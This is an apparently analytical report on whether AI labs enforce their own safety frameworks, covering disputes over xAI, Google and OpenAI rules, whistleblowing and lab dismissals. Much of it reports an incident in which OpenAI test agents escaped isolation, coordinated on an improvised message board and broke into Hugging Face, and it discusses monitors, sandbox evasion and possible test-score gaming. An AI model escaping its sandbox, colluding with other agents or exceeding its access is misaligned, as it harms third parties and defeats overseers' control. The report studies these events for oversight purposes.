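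Vague wording also distorts the list of companies known to have broken their commitments. It is very hard to show that a lab broke its promise if it promised only to consider a pause, so the companies that critics catch may simply be the ones that made precise commitments.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Much of the case against xAI, Google and OpenAI comes from this group. Because it looks for failures, the examples it finds can't show how often companies comply, and its interpretations of the rules need as much scrutiny as the companies' own.

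### A limit of 50% and a score of 71.9%

xAI's first framework, a draft from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. Gallagher reports that a fuller version followed in August, six months after the company's own deadline. It contained an unusually clear stop rule. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty, xAI would not deploy it. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%.

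xAI's defence was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. This isn't absurd, since a benchmark built around lying in conversation may say little about how a model edits software. But Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent, and coding models often do. An agent that misreports what it has done to a company's files could cause more trouble than a chatbot that misstates a fact.

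The defence relies on an exemption for coding models, which would count as part of the rule only if it was in the framework before the release. Gallagher mentions no such exemption. If there was none, xAI waived its limit almost as soon as it adopted it. California's Senate Bill 53 was not yet in force, and Gallagher reports no other consequence.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. Perhaps the company made the model more honest in order to comply, in which case the rule had some force after all. Its developers could also have worked on the test score until it passed. A result one point below the threshold is what one would expect to see either way.

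This release is the closest of the disputed ones to a visibly unenforced rule. Anyone at xAI could compare the two numbers and see that the company had released the model anyway. How staff interpreted the release is unknown. If they accepted that the test was wrong for a coding model, the episode would have taught them little about whether xAI enforces limits it considers appropriate.

### Seven days without a model card

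It is unclear whether Google ran the test that determines if it followed its Frontier Safety Framework. According to Gallagher's quotation, the framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

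The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (also called a system card), the safety report that a company publishes with a model. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that the public had access to a frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

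The jump from 31.1% to 84.6% somewhat overstates the change because it compares a special reasoning mode with an ordinary model. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't measure dangerous abilities. Neither point excuses Google, because the rule as quoted refers to performance in general, and a gain of this size would be hard to call immaterial.

Whether Google broke the rule depends on when it ran the additional evaluations. The quoted commitment is to evaluate, so if Google finished the tests before 12 February, its only failing was leaving the public uninformed for a week. If it ran them after the Midas Project's first question, it released the model in breach of its framework. The phrase "safe to launch" suggests that the tests came first. But the spokesperson's original answer, that the old evaluations were enough, would be strange if new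 ones already existed.

Google's own safety staff would know whether the tests were skipped or only the document was missing. They may have seen colleagues complete every test on time while outsiders assumed the tests had not been done. A missing document can therefore damage a company's reputation for following rules without leading its employees to believe that the rules are ignored. A model card published on time could also hide a rushed evaluation from everyone except the people who ran it.

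### OpenAI's missing condition

The parties in the OpenAI dispute agree on most of the facts but disagree about what the rule requires. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. For such models, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the required safeguards next to a description of the risk. One safeguard is protection against misalignment (a model that deceives its developers or works against them) for "large-scale internal deployment". The list attaches no further condition to this safeguard.

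The neighbouring description of the risk does include long-range autonomy as a condition. This roughly means the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over a long period without human direction. According to the description, models that can get round sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's other safety work "in conjunction with" such autonomy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) disclosed that the company monitored internal use of the model asynchronously, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards that its framework calls for. It also said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to OpenAI, the framework was meant to require these safeguards for a High model only if the model also has long-range autonomy, which the company believed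 GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework and thereby violating Senate Bill 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that the model had been through its full testing and governance process. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded to the claim of ambiguity by writing, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me."

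On the text alone, the critics have the better case. The framework lists the misalignment safeguards among those a High cybersecurity rating requires, with nothing to suggest that they are optional for some High models. But OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some basis. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from before the dispute, gives the critics' reading but qualifies it with "probably". It also makes sense to interpret a safeguard in light of the risk it is meant to address.

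Another passage in the framework, under the heading of long-range autonomy, could support either side. It calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any category. This may apply only to models with long-range autonomy, as OpenAI would presumably argue. If it applies to every High model, GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't the first to need such a report, because OpenAI had already treated other GPT-5 series models as High in biology and chemistry.

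The evidence for OpenAI's position is weaker than its argument from the framework's wording. Even if autonomy was a condition for requiring the safeguards, the company had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. OpenAI also treated uncertainty about autonomy differently from uncertainty about cybersecurity. It rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but it treated the lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason to leave the safeguards out.

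Some results in OpenAI's own system card should have made it hesitate. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. In OpenAI's favour, the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular tested it on. The evidence was mixed, as it had been for the cybersecurity rating, where OpenAI chose caution.

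Any rule that applies only above a capability threshold gives a company an incentive to find that its model is below it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. There is no evidence that such pressure decided the matter at OpenAI either, but it would be surprising if nobody there had felt it.

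The dispute had no visible consequence for OpenAI. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As an enforcement signal, the episode is closer to NASA's handling of the O-rings than to the unsigned permits on Piper Alpha. It gave employees reason to think that OpenAI may reinterpret a rule when a model conflicts with it shortly before launch, but not that the company ignores its procedures, since it went through its review process and put its reasoning in writing.

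### After the Hugging Face attack

The argument about autonomy returned in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that they had operated independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer say that its models lacked long-range autonomy. "Where are the safeguards now?" he asked, in an interview for Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*

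OpenAI's August account of its monitoring said the company had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every use of models with tools. OpenAI could argue that it still followed its framework, because a cybersecurity test may not count as a "large-scale internal deployment". If it doesn't, the framework's protection against misaligned models did not cover one of the most dangerous things OpenAI did with them, and the rule itself was at fault.

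Several experts also told Nolan that the attack seemed to meet the framework's "Critical" level, which would have triggered its stop rule. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought that the models met the "Critical" level on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough, which matters only for the first criterion.

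OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, but it called the incident unprecedented and promised a review. When it later rated Astra as its first Critical model, it said Astra had played no part in the attack. So OpenAI never publicly rated the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face as Critical, and it still hasn't publicly explained why the attack didn't meet that threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had asked for an explanation in July, arguing that if the attack didn't meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works.

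California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

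These are allegations, and the gap between 80 and 27 doesn't by itself prove a breach of the framework, because OpenAI may never have promised to publish every incident. The suit rests on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so a ruling might not settle what the framework means. The suit is still the most serious visible consequence any lab has faced in these disputes. But it followed an attack on another company, whereas the February dispute over a similar rule had led to no visible consequences. An OpenAI employee comparing the two could reasonably conclude that breaking a safety rule is risky mainly when something goes wrong afterwards.

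### Two frameworks and no risk tiers

By then OpenAI had a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sorts risks into tiers, with Tier 3 the most serious. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tier for the preview of GPT-5.6 it released in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted these omissions as violations of Senate Bill 53.

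This accusation looks weaker than the one in February because the framework's wording is looser than Forlini reports. Forlini says it commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a tier in all four categories, but OpenAI says that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and says the same of the loss-of-control tiers except where they concern AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch, but doesn't say that the details will include a tier.

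Readers can also work out some of the missing ratings. For cyber offence, the definition of Tier 3 is almost word for word the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, and OpenAI publicly rated Astra as Critical. The main gap is loss of control, which is not a category in the older framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long chapters on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model, including tests of whether it can evade a monitor, and those results bear directly on loss of control. But readers can't learn OpenAI's overall verdict from them, and that was probably the verdict people most wanted after a summer in which its agents had escaped from their test environment.

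OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the law. According to Gallagher, Anthropic similarly wrote a separate, much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework for Senate Bill 53 and kept the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company with two frameworks can follow one and neglect the other, and its staff have to work out which one it takes seriously.

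### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI also provides some of the best evidence that a framework can constrain a lab. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and then imposed stricter controls on Astra. On 18 August it said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to environments that met the new standard, and that the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It didn't restart its large reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

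In early August, members of OpenAI's technical staff said publicly at the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Employees probably already knew, since many of them must have had experiments waiting in the queue.

It is less clear whether OpenAI strictly obeyed the stop rule, since some work on Astra continued. But the rule requires a halt only until the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, not until they are in place. On that reading, OpenAI could have resumed as soon as it had written down the new requirements, and it did more than the rule demanded by keeping workloads paused until they complied. OpenAI itself judged whether the requirements were good enough, and it offered some evidence for that judgement, including a test modelled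 on the July attack. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of attempts, and Astra did so in none.

It is also unclear how much the framework influenced OpenAI's decisions. The two-week pause came after the attack and before OpenAI had said that Astra might be Critical, so OpenAI could have paused out of embarrassment over the events of July, even without a written rule. The strict controls on Astra are better evidence, because OpenAI explicitly tied them to the Critical threshold and said that Astra had nothing to do with the attack. But OpenAI made that decision within weeks of a public disaster. It would be stronger evidence if a company followed a stop rule when there had been no recent incident and a competitor was about to launch.

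Anthropic provides a weaker example. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic may have lost customers as a result, but being cautious about a release isn't the same as obeying a rule, and the company had dropped its general promise to pause four months earlier. To learn how often frameworks change what labs do, researchers would have to check every release, including the uneventful ones, against the rules in force that day. No study found so far has done this.

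The table covers what outsiders could see. Employees may have seen more, including discipline or delays that the companies never announced.

| Rule | Event | Company's reply | Visible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: no deployment if a model lies more than 50% of the time on MASK | Grok Code Fast 1 released with a score of 71.9%, 2025 | The limit didn't apply to a coding model | None reported |
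| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex released without the full safeguards, February 2026 | The wording was ambiguous, and the model lacked long-range autonomy | None; the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation |
| Google: new evaluations after a material increase in performance | Updated Deep Think released with no new evaluation published, February 2026 | Earlier evaluations applied; Google later said it had run more | None reported; a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared a week later |
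| OpenAI: halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | Unreleased model attacked Hugging Face, July 2026 | No answer on whether the model was Critical; promised a review | Two-week pause in some training; lawsuit by California in November |
| OpenAI: use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publish details of assessments | No tiers published for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026 | Confident in its compliance | None reported |
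| OpenAI: halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | Astra possibly Critical in August 2026, confirmed in September | Delayed parts of development, then judged the safeguards sufficient | Many workloads paused; large training run on hold until 28 August |

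## How do safety sign-offs and internal rules work in practice inside the labs?

On paper, specialists at the AI labs test a model and senior executives decide whether it may go ahead, usually after advice from a committee or a named officer. Accounts of what happens in practice come mostly from OpenAI. They describe leaders whose launch dates and budgets left little time or money for safety work and, in the summer of 2026, staff who saw alarming behaviour but apparently had no clear rule requiring them to stop it. They contain hardly any evidence that engineers ignored rules because colleagues had got away with it.

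### Who tests, who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the group assesses what frontier models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate, oversees the Preparedness Framework, and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Under the April 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so they could in principle find out whether the leaders had followed the advice.

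OpenAI used to have one team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. It split up the team in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk, and no single team now has an overview of all the risks.

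Johannes Heidecke, who became head of safety systems in 2024, has also left. WIRED's report on his departure quotes a warning that OpenAI has "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Mark Chen, the company's research chief, told WIRED that safety work should be integrated with model development and have an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. A safety specialist who works alongside the people building a model will probably hear about problems sooner, but may find it harder to oppose its launch.

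Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's Risk Reports. Under the October 2024 version of the company's policy, they also decided whether safeguards were sufficient. Before going ahead, they had to share such decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, but the policy did not require the directors' consent.

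The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework named three councils, two at Google DeepMind and one for Google as a whole, that might review and approve the response when a model reached a warning threshold. It did not specify which of them would act in a given case, so an employee who thought a decision was wrong might have struggled to find out who had made it.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive is responsible for both revenue and safety, so his approval alone can't reassure staff that anyone independent weighed the launch against the rule. The board can provide that check, but only for decisions it hears about. At NASA, for example, Lawrence Mulloy's superiors didn't know about his waivers.

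### How staff report a breach

OpenAI's framework directs employees to raise suspected violations through the company's policy on raising concerns, and the company promises to investigate them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that the policy is general and offers few specific protections. Reports go through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and dismissed staff could lose lucrative future payouts.

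Anthropic's October 2024 policy let staff anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who enforces the rules. The company also promised a route to the board for complaints about the officer. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic hadn't yet released its wider whistleblowing policy.

The companies' descriptions of their own policies are more reassuring. Four companies said, for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that they explicitly protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if the person reporting isn't certain that anyone has broken a rule. That protection matters in a lab because an engineer may notice that a test result is missing without knowing whether somebody skipped the test.

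Outsiders can't easily check how whistleblowing policies work in practice. According to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its policy, and only after public pressure over agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. None of the companies published figures on how many reports they had received or what came of them. Such figures would help employees as much as outsiders. If a lab announced that it had investigated 30 reports and acted on 12, staff could take into account discipline they never saw, as the model of belief updating requires, without learning anyone's name.

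### Anthropic's account of its own lapses

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and published some of the ways it had fallen short. Staff had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it had been unclear how they should record changes to placeholder evaluations. Some tests had left out standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, that might have slightly improved its performance. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk.

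The weak testing may be the most serious of the three, because a test that underestimates a model could place it below a threshold it has crossed. The three-day delay is trivial, which makes publishing it a useful signal, much like enforcing a silly rule in the simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. An Anthropic employee who read about the delay could conclude that somebody was checking the dates.

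Anthropic announced no consequences for any individual after reviewing its compliance with its own safety policy. It concluded, among other things, that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company had to track compliance better. Anthropic also chose what to look for and what to publish, so the review can't show how many lapses it missed. Still, it is a rare case of a lab admitting to breaches that outsiders hadn't discovered.

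### Launch dates and promised computers

Older accounts from OpenAI are mostly about its leaders and its partner Microsoft, not ordinary employees. The two companies shared a safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. He added that the board did nothing to stop the wider release after it found out. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models. It later acknowledged that some had used an early GPT-4, and that the board hadn't reviewed those tests beforehand, though it approved them afterwards.

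Based on the facts Microsoft conceded, this is close to a visibly unenforced rule. Microsoft skipped a required approval, at least some people at OpenAI heard about it, and the approval came later anyway. But Kokotajlo heard about the missing approval from others, and it is unclear how many of his colleagues knew. The tests also took place before OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, so they are weak evidence of how staff regard the company's current rules.

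In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o, which it launched that May, into about a week. Longterm Wiki mentions reports of less than a week. Employees received invitations to the launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Nobody seems to have broken a written rule, because the framework set no minimum time for testing. But testers who completed every step could still have concluded that the launch date was fixed whatever they found, and that the sign-off was therefore a formality. OpenAI later delayed work on its Astra model, in August 2026, but only after its agents had attacked another company.

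OpenAI made a more specific promise in mid-2023, when it pledged a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which was working out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. According to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised in April 2026, the team got only around 1% to 2%, some of it on the company's oldest hardware. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and described his team as "struggling for compute" (Lawfare). OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as he and Sutskever had left.

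The wording of the pledge gives OpenAI a partial defence. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, so the team could have received most of its share later. OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year, which made that defence hard to test. Staff on the team would have noticed a shortage whenever an experiment had to wait, and would have seen that nobody forced the leadership to keep its promise. That is clearer evidence of weak enforcement than a disputed clause in a framework.

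OpenAI now spends heavily on at least one kind of safety work, monitoring its most capable models during reinforcement learning. That money pays for oversight of current models, not for the long-term research OpenAI promised in 2023. But a monitor that must be on before training can start is harder to underfund than a research team that has to ask for funding.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

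OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the most detailed description any lab has given of how its internal safeguards failed. The company published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

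Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of which employees knew what comes from OpenAI alone.

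By that account, staff had several chances to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
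| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | They took the service offline and restricted its replacement; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alarm | Staff investigated, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and stopped the tests |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after on-call staff let the test continue. The May warning also mattered because some of the agents that later set up a new message board had been trained while the earlier board and the unauthorised route to the internet were still open.

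### Which rules applied?

OpenAI required these tests to run in isolation from the public internet. Isolation mattered more than usual because the company had turned off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The agents got round the isolation, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an employee broke the rule. Other protections didn't cover the tests. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had focused it on employees' use of models for coding, not on research workloads.

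The rules seem to have been least detailed on what staff should do once the isolation failed. In June, the on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required", which suggests they asked whether anything obliged them to stop and found that nothing did. OpenAI's remedies also suggest that the rules had gaps. It is defining how severe an incident must be before staff escalate it, specifying which teams must take part in the response, and clarifying who may pause a workload, which some staff probably did not know.

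Information also failed to reach the right people. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but when OpenAI dealt with the outage in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board or didn't understand its significance. Information similarly failed to pass between the two shifts on Piper Alpha. The people who allowed the tests to resume may have thought they had fixed the problem, so this failure is different from learning to ignore a rule.

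Employees could still have learned something from the June decision. An engineer who saw a test continue after an alarm might reasonably have expected the same after the next alarm, and worried less about causing one. This is a guess, because neither investigation asked staff what they concluded.

Under its new procedure, OpenAI expects on-call staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Being unsure is now enough reason to stop. That should make it easier for a junior employee to halt an expensive test, as long as managers don't punish her when the alarm turns out to be false.

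OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI revised the monitoring after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and in June they let the test run. Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, and the company expanded its coverage.

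### Ignored, or missed?

California's Attorney General took a harsher view of the same events, alleging in a November lawsuit that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Only staff who ignored the signs would have known that something was wrong and carried on anyway. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly concluded that OpenAI both missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's timeline gives some support to both claims, since the responders understood the June alarm fairly well but the leaders apparently didn't hear about the message board.

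California doesn't name any specific internal policies in the paragraph that makes the allegation about them. The state blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It makes all its claims on "information and belief", the usual legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but hasn't yet proved. It also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents from investigators. If that is true, it would help to explain why there is so little public evidence of internal breaches.

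Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* but printed no reply. OpenAI's technical report, published almost three months earlier, addresses some of the state's points. The company conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but said that its controls had reflected its understanding of the threat at the time and that the agents had got out through flaws nobody knew about. It also rejected the idea that the models had been running as they would in a product, since it had turned off safeguards to measure their abilities. California treats the decision to turn off safeguards as evidence of recklessness.

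The two accounts also differ on who discovered the attack. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it. In OpenAI's account, Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection four days later while investigating its own alarm. Neither account establishes whether anyone broke an internal policy. To decide that, a court would need the policies in force that summer and the records of the on-call staff's decision.

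### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

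He objects mainly to OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the models become more capable. He wants labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection, but he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He considered staying to push for changes, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big ones.

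OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He listed improvements to security, training, monitoring and outside evaluation. OpenAI's pauses in August support the claim that it sometimes slows down, but the complaint about workload could still be valid, since a company can pause a training run while the people who write its safety reports are still rushing to finish them.

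Robinson was well placed to see sign-offs fail, because compiling safety reports involves chasing the results that go into them. In the passages that news outlets quoted, he describes people with too little time and too little relevant experience, but not a colleague breaking a rule or a leader waiving one. He also argues that specific rules and new laws won't be enough and that labs need stronger incentives from outside, so if he is right, OpenAI could still be unsafe even if it enforced all its rules.

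Robinson's account therefore fits the time-pressure explanation better than the idea that staff learn from unpunished breaches. It also can't establish what OpenAI's safety climate is like, because one person can't show that his colleagues share his view. But Leike made a similar complaint from a different team more than two years earlier, which makes it less likely that Robinson was describing only his own job.

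### Did staff treat the rules as optional?

There is reasonable evidence that leaders put other goals ahead of safety commitments. The computing pledge is the clearest example at OpenAI, because it promised a specific amount and the team apparently received far less. The Bing tests are the clearest case of someone skipping a required approval, but Microsoft skipped it, not OpenAI. The events before the Hugging Face attack mostly point to missing or unclear rules. The on-call staff's decision looks bad in hindsight, but they apparently had the authority to make it.

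None of this shows that engineers follow the rules. OpenAI wrote its technical report to explain what its models did and how its systems failed, so the report might not mention an employee who skipped a step. Former employees tend to write about leaders. An engineer who ignores an access review has no reason to tell a journalist, and her colleagues may not think it worth mentioning. No AI lab has published anything like the university inspection records that Basbug and colleagues analysed, so small breaches would leave no public trace.

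The accounts support the earlier steps of the argument. Staff at OpenAI have seen leaders fall short of a public commitment, and the only visible consequence in 2024 was that the people who complained left. It is unknown whether this made anyone more careless about internal rules. It could equally have made some of them more careful, since Leike and Robinson responded by resigning rather than lowering their own standards.

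### Who speaks, and what the others think

People who speak publicly about the labs are an unusual group. They have often worked on safety, already left their lab and felt strongly enough to accept the consequences. The leading labs employ thousands of people, but AIWI, a non-profit that supports insiders who raise concerns about AI, has documented six named cases and 16 anonymous ones. It reports that anonymous disclosures now far outnumber public ones. Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm, but wrote that the decision to speak was his alone.

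This selection could exaggerate the problem, because satisfied employees rarely write about why they stay. It could also hide some of it, because current staff could lose their jobs and future payouts by speaking out. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak shortly before Robinson resigned. People don't always leave because they object to a company's rules, either. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that John Schulman and Lilian Weng, two of the safety leaders who left OpenAI in 2024, later joined other AI companies.

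There is little evidence on whether lab staff doubt that safety rules will be enforced, and surveying a broad sample of them would help. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes the co-author of a report for the US government, who said the level of concern among lab workers was "difficult to overstate". This shows that some staff were worried, but it doesn't show that they doubted anyone would enforce the rules.

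*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many current and former insiders interviewed didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One admitted to being poorly informed about the procedures. Someone who doesn't know how to report a breach probably also doesn't know what usually happens after a report. But the interviewers were campaigners who want the policies published, and "many" could mean anything from a handful to a majority.

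A survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University is under way for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns staff might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. No results have appeared yet.

Even good survey results will have limits. Employees volunteer to take part, so those with a grievance may be more likely to answer. They don't have to name their employer, and AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies, so it would be hard to tell whether staff trust the rules more at a lab that enforces them. The questions are also about speaking up, not following rules. A lab could ask its engineers what their manager would do about a skipped access review, much as Peters asked coal miners about their supervisors, and compare the answers with what managers had actually done.

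## What have labs punished, and when have they stopped work for safety?

In the best-documented recent punishment at an AI lab, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The news broke on 1 October 2026. That summer and autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic also halted training or held back a model several times, mostly after their models had caused alarm. These events gave staff some evidence of how their leaders treat confidentiality and danger, but very little of what would happen to an engineer who broke a safety rule.

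### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently. Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to run.

In its first statement, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed breaches of "established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

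The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They say that they acted within "the working norms of the time". Their individual cases are quite different.

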